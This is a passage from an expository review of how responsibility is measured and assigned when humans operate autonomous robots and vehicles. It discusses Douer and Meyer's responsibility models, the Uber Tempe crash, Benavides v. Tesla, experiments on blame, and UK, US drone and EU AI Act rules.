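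The model also gives the operator the same share whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator vetoes it, steps five and six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Douer and Meyer conclude that this difference is not always as substantial as people think. But they get this result by leaving out time, the main difference between the two arrangements. If the operator is still thinking when the deadline passes, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, while one that only a veto can stop fires.

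### What people did and what they felt

Real operators don't combine information perfectly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the calculated shares with the behaviour of 60 students in a simulated quality check. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and accepted it as intact or rejected it as defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths of the two kinds overlapped. A red or green square showed how a classification system had classified the item. Students gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

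The researchers varied how much the lengths overlapped so that half of the students were weak judges (d′ of 1) and half were strong ones (d′ of 2.3). Every student worked with both a weak and a strong system for 100 trials each, and the first 50 trials with each system were practice. The researchers calculated a measured share from the students' choices, using the same formula as for the predicted share. The students also rated how much they agreed with three statements about their contribution, for example that they had relied more on the system than on their own abilities.

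In a second experiment, 30 students, all weak judges, used two strong systems. One had the same settings as before. The other was extremely cautious and caught 99.6 percent of defective items, but it also flagged 65 percent of intact ones.

| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
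| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong but cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The students intervened far too much when their own judgment was weak and the system was strong, and the second experiment reproduced this almost exactly. They combined the information so poorly that their decisions with the system's help had an effective d′ of 2.0. The system's own d′ was 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square.

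The gap between 12 and 46 percent corresponds to a modest difference in behaviour. These shares imply that an ideal student would have reversed about one recommendation in 60, while the actual students reversed about one in ten. Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability, which fits the finding that the students adjusted their standards for rejecting an item too little when the square changed colour. The students noticed that the strong system was better than the weak one, but they seem to have underestimated how far they should defer to it.

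Across the six conditions, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, but correlation doesn't measure whether the levels match. The measured share rose by only about 0.6 points for each point of the predicted share, so the model is much better at ranking situations than at forecasting how much people will intervene.

Students' ratings of their own contribution also closely followed their measured share, with a correlation of 0.94, and Douer and Meyer conclude that students judged their contribution "quite accurately". But they rescaled both measures before comparing them, so the result shows that students knew when they were contributing more, but not that they knew how much they contributed. If 1 on the rating scale meant no contribution and 7 meant all of it, the students would have underestimated their share in all six conditions, typically by about 20 percentage points.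 Nobody told them to read the scale that way, so this is only suggestive.

There is better evidence that such misjudgements could come from the operator's impression of the machine. The students' ratings of their own contribution depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much they had actually contributed. Strong judges with the weak system and weak judges with the cautious system both had a measured share of 85 percent, but the weak judges felt they had contributed less. An operator who misjudges the machine will probably misjudge her own contribution too.

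The participants were mostly engineering students who judged rectangles for small rewards and got immediate feedback on every answer. Few robot operators find out so quickly whether they were right, which should make it harder for them to judge the machine or themselves.

### A false alarm in a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty, compared with roughly 3,900 correct alerts. An operator who acts on the false alert ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead spend 15 minutes climbing up to look inside, which costs 750 shekels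 if the alert is correct.

By the threshold rule, climbing up is worthwhile only if the chance of a false alert is above 750 / (750 + 5,040), or 13 percent. Operators estimated they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90 percent of the time. But even when an operator believes a container still has milk in it, the chance that the alert is false is only 0.2 percent. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, and the operator's share is zero.

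The researchers then described three incidents to five people who worked at the factory. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought he bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held him fully responsible. In another incident, the operator did climb up, found that the alert was correct and delayed production by 15 minutes. Most of the five thought he had acted properly, but three still held him responsible for the cost of the delay. With only five respondents, these answers are anecdotal, as the researchers acknowledge.

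The managers may have had a point about the first incident. The shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full container usually lasts four hours, so the alert was far more suspicious than the average alert the calculation is based on. The supervisor complained that the operator could have called him. A call takes much less time than 15 minutes on a ladder, but the calculation includes only two options, flushing and climbing. The zero is correct for a general policy of obeying alerts, but much less convincing for this particular alert.

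### Careless reversals and rare rescues

More basically, the measure doesn't account for why an operator reverses a recommendation. An operator who reverses one whenever a twenty-sided die shows a 1 has a share of 0.29, the same as a colleague who reverses 5 percent after careful thought. Part of the students' excess intervention could have been inconsistency, and Douer and Meyer needed additional measures to argue for overconfidence because the measured share alone can't separate the two. Their predicted share avoids this problem because it assumes an ideal operator, who never reverses a recommendation at random, but it therefore doesn't describe any real operator.

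A conscientious operator can also score too low. Suppose that she and the robot are each right 90 percent of the time, make their mistakes independently and face "go" and "stop" situations equally often. Even if she never looks at its recommendation, they will agree in 82 percent of cases, because both are usually right. Her share is only 0.68, although her decision alone settles every outcome, because Douer and Meyer designed their measure to capture the person's unique contribution. A low share can therefore describe either an operator who defers or one who reaches the same answers independently, and only the second would catch a new kind of mistake.

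The formula's most serious limitation for high-risk decisions is that it ignores the stakes. Suppose a robot makes one deadly mistake in every 1,000 recommendations, and the operator catches every mistake but changes nothing else. Her share is about 0.01. The operator with the die has a share more than 25 times as large, but has probably made the robot more dangerous. A low share is therefore not enough to show that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", as Douer and Meyer warn. It shows that the operator seldom changes the outcome, but a good safeguard on a reliable machine should seldom need to change it.

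The formula also assumes that neither the operator's behavior nor the machine's changes over time. Learning, fatigue and the fading attention of people who monitor a machine for months all break this assumption. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this and suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it stabilizes. That would work for a classification task with thousands of decisions, but a monitor who steps in twice a year provides too little data.

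### Judging a single decision

An accident investigator usually cares about one decision, so there is no distribution to average over. Douer and Meyer acknowledged in their paper on the experiments that their measures could not handle this. They therefore added two measures for a single past event in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). If the machine dictated the action, as in automatic emergency braking, they set the person's share of responsibility at zero. If the person made the final choice, they measure how much of the information behind it was the person's own and how reasonable the choice was.

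In one example, a machine reports an event, such as a fault, that occurs in 20 percent of cases. From the machine's report alone, the chance of a real fault is 72 percent. But the operator has seen strong evidence against a fault, and from that evidence alone the chance is 1 percent. Combining both correctly gives 8 percent. She dismisses the warning, but there is a fault.

The first measure compares the combined estimate with the other two:

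share in the information = D(combined, machine only) / [D(combined, machine only) + D(combined, own only)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here the distances are 0.58 and 0.16, and the operator's share is 79 percent, which means she supplied most of the information behind a decision that went wrong. The second measure compares the expected value of her choice with that of the best available one, and on it she scores 1, the maximum. Dismissing the warning was the right decision given the evidence, though it ends badly in 8 percent of such cases.

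This is an improvement because it separates influencing an outcome from being at fault for it. It would also expose the operator who rolls a die, since most of that operator's reversals would score badly for reasonableness. But an investigator must still reconstruct what the operator saw and how strong that evidence was, and will rarely have numbers for either.

The reasonableness score also has a technical weakness, because it depends on the units used to measure gains and losses. The score is e raised to the value of the chosen action, divided by e raised to the value of the best one. In one of the paper's cases, the second-best choice scores 78 percent. If the same gains and losses were expressed in units a tenth of the size, every figure would be ten times larger and the score would fall to about 9 percent, although the decision would be the same.

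George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure influence without averaging over many events. They compare the number of safe movements one party leaves another with the number it would have left by behaving as expected. Suppose a robot that keeps to its path would leave a pedestrian ten safe ways to move, but it cuts across and leaves four. The robot's causal responsibility for the pedestrian's path is then (10 − 4) / 10, or 0.6. Movements that end in a collision don't count, so worthless alternatives, like those that made Faas and colleagues' participants feel responsible, wouldn't raise a person's score. The result depends heavily on what counts as expected behaviour, which could be anything from keeping the same speed to making room for others. George and colleagues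 have demonstrated the measure on simulated encounters between moving agents, and it would need adapting for someone who answers questions at a screen.

None of these measures can establish whether a person is morally responsible. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, note that moral responsibility is generally agreed to involve intention and knowledge as well. Douer and Meyer treat causal responsibility as only one condition for blame, and their reasonableness score takes into account what the person could have known.

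Qi and colleagues assign responsibility by asking what would have happened if a human had made the decision without the machine. If the human would have avoided the bad outcome, they hold the machine and whoever designed its rule for requesting help responsible. If the human would have failed too, they hold the person who answered responsible if the machine asked for help, and the machine and the rule's designer responsible if it didn't.

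This works best when the person asked knows as much as someone who had been in charge all along. A remote helper with a few camera views and a few seconds to answer may know much less. In Austin the car asked for help and the helper gave the wrong answer, but a driver at the scene might have seen the flashing lights and waited. If so, the rule that Qi and colleagues propose would assign responsibility to the car and the designer because the car should have asked for help, even though it did.

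## Who is held responsible when an autonomous robot causes harm

An operator may determine very little of what a robot does and still be taken to court when it hurts someone. Blame is the responsibility that observers, employers or courts assign after harm, and it depends only partly on causal responsibility. Some scholars predict that when a machine makes the decisions, nobody can fairly be blamed, while others predict that blame will fall on whichever person was nearest to the machine.

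### A gap or a scapegoat

Andreas Matthias named the first prediction in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires them to know how it will behave and to be able to change that.
2. A machine that learns while it is in use changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
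3. Blaming the machine itself makes no sense.
4. Some of the harm such machines cause will therefore have nobody who can fairly answer for it.

Matthias thought that society must either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, its commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for its deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

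The second step of Matthias's argument is the easiest to attack. Many robots do not learn while in use. A robotaxi typically runs a fixed version of its software until the company sends an update, and engineers can test that version beforehand. Even when a machine keeps learning, people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. The Director who approved Autosub3's last missions under the ice could not know whether the vehicle would come back, but he knew roughly how likely his team thought a loss was and accepted that risk, so he would still have been responsible for a loss.

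Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied similarly to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argue that regulators should decide how often a robot may fail, and engineers should build it to that standard. If the standard was too lax or the robot falls short of it, there is someone to blame. If a robot meets a well-chosen standard and still kills somebody, there may be nobody to blame, and they find this small gap in responsibility acceptable. The law can also make a company pay compensation without proof that it did anything wrong, although this is not the same as blaming it.

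The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes the opposite prediction. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way, but that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it instead of the operator. She observes that control over an automated system is spread among many people and pieces of software, yet people still look for one person who was in charge, as they did before such systems existed. The operator is the most visible candidate, and the manufacturer has a strong incentive to call the accident human error. Her main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France 447. A remote helper like the one who answered "No" in Austin could be in a similar position.

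Case histories of this kind can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, because researchers are most likely to choose accidents in which the operator seems to have taken too much of the blame. Applying the idea also requires a standard for how much blame would have been fair. Some operators are careless, and calling them crumple zones doesn't settle how much blame they deserve.

The two predictions could both be true of the same accident, because the responsibility gap concerns whom it would be *fair* to blame, while the moral crumple zone concerns whom people *do* blame. The operator would then be blamed even though it would be fair to blame no one. To tell whether this happens, we need to know what the people involved could have done and who was blamed or punished.

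### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

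| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | – | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
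| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

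Several decisions by Uber's engineers had shaped that sequence long before the car reached Mill Avenue:

- The software made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.
- Whenever it changed its mind about what an object was, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman who had been walking towards its lane for several seconds as something that had only just appeared.
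- In an emergency it suppressed braking for one second, without warning the operator. After that second it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make it less severe.
- Uber's system switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever it drove, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

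The software's prediction errors mattered more than the one-second pause, because they had already wasted more than four seconds when the pause began. Uber also limited how suddenly the car could brake. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, within those limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 miles per hour if it had started braking immediately instead of pausing. Volvo's system would probably have done much better. Volvo simulated 20 slightly different possible paths for Herzberg, and the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

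Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the pause because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The threshold rule for stopping involves the same trade-off, but here the threshold also depends on how many of the car's missed hazards the operator is expected to catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that designers consider a missed hazard 99 times as bad as a needless stop, so that the car should brake when the probability of a hazard is above 1 percent. If they expect the operator to catch 95 percent of the hazards that the car misses, a miss by the car is only about five times as bad as a needless stop, and the threshold rises to about 17 percent. If the operator actually catches only half, the threshold should have been about 2 percent. A design that relies on a vigilant person therefore depends on an accurate estimate of how vigilant that person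 will be.

Vasquez was not vigilant. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Records from the streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported events, but its data showed no such use. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said instead that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

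An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, according to the NTSB. A police officer who drove the same car along the road four nights later could see a colleague in similar clothing from 637 feet away. That test somewhat overstates how well a driver could see, since the officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew to look for someone. But the line of sight was clear for at least the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, and Vasquez was looking elsewhere for nearly all of that time. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded to an alert that came 0.2 seconds before the impact, but an operator who was watching the road would not have needed it.

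Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly. When she started her training, the company put two people in each test car. In autumn 2017 it gave both people's duties to a single operator, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division and no manager whose only task was safety. It filmed its operators but usually looked at the recordings only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Because it seldom checked, other operators had probably broken the rule too. The investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven that route 73 times in autonomous mode, and at the end of 2017 Uber rewarded her for her performance.

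The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. By law the board does not assign blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Still, newspapers and prosecutors are likely to read "probable cause" and "contributing factors" as a ranking of blame.

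Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the person in the driver's seat. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision to a neighbouring county. There, County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her one-page letter doesn't explain why. She also warned that the widely seen video of the crash was probably misleading, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. She then sent the case back. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that a crash had been inevitable with only one person in the car.

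Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Fortune, 2019). It later put a second person back in its cars, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the pause. Uber's own simulation suggested that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

The idea of a responsibility gap fits this accident badly, because investigators could trace almost every step to a decision that somebody had made. There were too many candidates for blame, which the philosopher Maximilian Kiener calls responsibility abundance. The moral crumple zone fits better, because the operator was the only person prosecuted. The fit is still imperfect, since Elish's operators have little real control, while Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view. The strongest argument on her behalf is that the NTSB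 calls long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If most people in that seat would sooner or later stop watching, punishing one of them does little to protect the next pedestrian, although this argument applies much better to an operator whose mind wanders than to one who watches a television show.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty over the crash in Tempe, so no jury divided the fault. In August 2025, a jury in Miami did so for a 2019 crash. On 25 April that year, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the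 SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee, the driver, had already settled with the family and was not part of the trial, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*. The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" had misled him about how safe the car was and that defects in the car contributed to the crash. Tesla blamed McGee alone and has said that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Missy Cummings, who proposed the idea of the moral buffer, was one of the plaintiffs' experts. Tesla had tried to exclude her evidence, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

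The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee, the driver, 67 percent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owes a third of that, about $43 million, with $19.5 million going to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla must also pay all of the $200 million the jury added in punitive damages. News reports put the verdict at either $329 million or $243 million, depending on whether they include McGee's share.

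Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups, including an association of insurers, support Tesla's appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The attorneys general of the three states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The plaintiffs answered in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence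 (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, so the outcome remains open (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This confuses how much a party contributed to a crash with how badly it behaved. A company could be a third at fault because of an honest engineering error or because of advertising it knew to be misleading, and only the misleading advertising would deserve punishment. The central dispute is whether Tesla did anything of that kind, which can't be determined from its 33 percent share of the fault.

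The two cases are too different to show a trend, even though the operator took the blame in 2018 and the company took more of it in 2025. Criminal law decides whether one defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide fault by percentage. Plaintiffs also tend to sue companies that can pay damages. Operators of partly automated cars still face criminal charges on their own. NHPR mentions a driver whose Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in California in December 2019 and killed two people. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what was probably the first felony case of its kind.

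Even so, the Miami verdict counts against a strong version of Elish's prediction. The driver admitted that he had taken his eyes off the road to look for a phone, but the jury still assigned a third of the fault to the manufacturer.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Court cases differ in too many ways to show what makes people blame an operator. Experiments can change one thing at a time, usually in a written story. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake while processing loans. In some stories both members were human, and in others one was an AI system. The stories didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated one human member's responsibility from 0 to 100. Some imagined being that person, and others judged a stranger.

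| Study and mistake | Whose responsibility | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, discrimination | Their own | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2, serious harm | A stranger's | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| 2, minor harm | A stranger's | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3, irresponsible lending | Their own | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4, discrimination | A stranger's | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| 4, discrimination | Their own | 45.3 | 55.6 |

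In every comparison, participants held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points. The researchers attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as working within limits set by others, and the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. Neither ratings of whether the AI had a mind nor a feeling that AI threatened the participant's own worth explained the effect.

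Nyilasy and colleagues also say that the effect is strong enough to overcome the self-serving bias, people's tendency to shift blame away from themselves. The fourth study supports a weaker claim, because the bias remained. Participants rated themselves less responsible than a stranger, by about 10 points when the partner was a human and 8 when it was an AI. Working with an AI raised their ratings of themselves, but only to about the level given to a stranger with a human partner. All four studies used hypothetical scenarios about bank loans, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. With four results in the same direction, the basic effect is probably real for this kind of story. It is less clear that a loan officer whose job was at stake would accept as much responsibility rather than blame the software.

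Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) summarises research by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot described as non-autonomous about as much as they blamed circumstances, but blamed a robot described as autonomous almost as much as they blamed a human. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a driving study in which people held humans less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because the humans seemed to have less control.

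Differences in what the experiments compared explain most of this conflict. Furlough and colleagues compared a more autonomous robot with a less autonomous one. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague in the same role, and participants considered the AI less autonomous. In both cases, the party that seemed freer to choose got more of the blame. If this explanation is right, an operator's share of the blame should shrink as robots become more autonomous, but it should stay larger than if a human colleague had done the robot's part.

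Blame also depends on the task. A loan officer can think an application over and send it back, so people will naturally say that she should have stepped in. A passenger in a driverless car can't do this, although Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite a study in which people blamed even passengers who had no control, partly on the grounds that they should have foreseen that the car might cause harm. Blame also depends on who made a mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues found in 2020 that when only the human or only the car had erred, people blamed the one that had erred. When both had erred, people blamed the car less. Both erred in Tempe, and also in Key Largo if the jury was right.

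Stedtler and Leventi mention another experiment that doesn't fit this pattern, in which people assigned *more* responsibility to partners that seemed less capable of acting and reasoning for themselves. Researchers also measure autonomy, agency and control in different ways, which makes it easy to explain almost any result afterwards.

If blame depends on how autonomous a robot seems, a company's description of its robot could affect who is blamed. A name like "Autopilot" suggests a machine that needs little help. That may lead drivers to pay less attention, as the plaintiffs in Miami argued, but it may also make a jury expect more of the manufacturer. Nobody seems to have tested this against real verdicts.

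Those who judge may also be the people who would do the job. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, about ambulances that drive themselves. The questionnaire made clear that the crew would not have to touch the steering wheel or the pedals. It then asked who would be most responsible for a crash:

| Most responsible | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
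| The crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| The driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| The fire department | 5 | 6 |

Eighteen people named the crew in both situations, and on average they gave it about 85 percent of the responsibility. They expect to answer for a vehicle that they would not be driving, perhaps while treating a patient in the back. However, the sample was very small, and all 34 respondents worked at the same station. Even if they had been randomly selected from Japanese fire-service staff, a result of 21 out of 34 would be compatible with a share of all staff anywhere from 45 to 76 percent. Only one respondent had ever used a highly automated driving service. They also answered the two versions of the question one after the other, which may have encouraged them to repeat their answers.

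Professional duty may explain their answers. Crews already answer for what happens to their ambulance, and they may still feel responsible when it drives itself. But workers don't always judge themselves so severely. The control-room operator in the Israeli dairy blamed himself far less than his managers did. One respondent in Himeji would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while it was on.

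### Laws that settle the question in advance

That respondent wanted to know beforehand who would be held responsible for a crash. Legislators can decide this, and three sets of rules assign responsibility in very different ways.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in shifting responsibility from the driver to a company. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is not criminally liable for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that arise from how the car drove itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. For cars without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must deal with problems during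 the journey. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act does reduce people's responsibility for decisions in practice, but only for those whom the robot has already relieved of the driving. Its first condition excludes any car that needs a person to watch it, so it would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Monitors, whose job is harder, remain as exposed to liability as before. The Act also makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself, which addresses the plaintiffs' complaint in Miami.

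The user can also lose this protection during a journey. The car may issue a "transition demand", a call for her to take over, and she is legally the driver again once the allowed time runs out. The Act requires the demand to leave her enough time, and the car has to be able to cope safely if she doesn't respond. Detailed rules and, eventually, courts will determine how much time is enough. Average takeover times from experiments are a poor guide because some drivers need much longer. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

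American rules for small drones have so far kept responsibility with a human pilot. Under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, every flight has a remote pilot in command who is "directly responsible" for it and has the final say. The pilot or an observer must normally be able to see the drone. A company can get permission to fly it out of sight, but that permission does not by itself relieve the pilot of responsibility, even when software does nearly all the flying.

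In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. There would be no individual pilot. The company would hold a permit or certificate and be responsible for its flights, with an operations supervisor in overall charge. Flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene when necessary using a few simple commands, but they would not steer. Shifting the legal duty from a person to a company makes sense when one person may be looking after many aircraft. But a coordinator would still be the last person who might have prevented a crash, with fewer means of doing so than a pilot has, and her employer could still dismiss her afterwards even though the company is legally responsible.

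Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as assessing whether a person should get credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products.

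Few of the robots in the cases above would come under Article 14. The Act excludes military systems, and it leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety rules, which are supposed to take its requirements into account later. Where the Act does apply, it gives the overseer no immunity, and it could help or hurt her case. If her employer gave her two hours of training and 20 systems to watch, she can point to a legal duty that the employer broke. But if the paperwork shows that she was trained and had a working stop button, it is easier to ask why she didn't press it. Knowing about automation bias may help her a little, but it did not stop Skitka's students from following wrong instructions.
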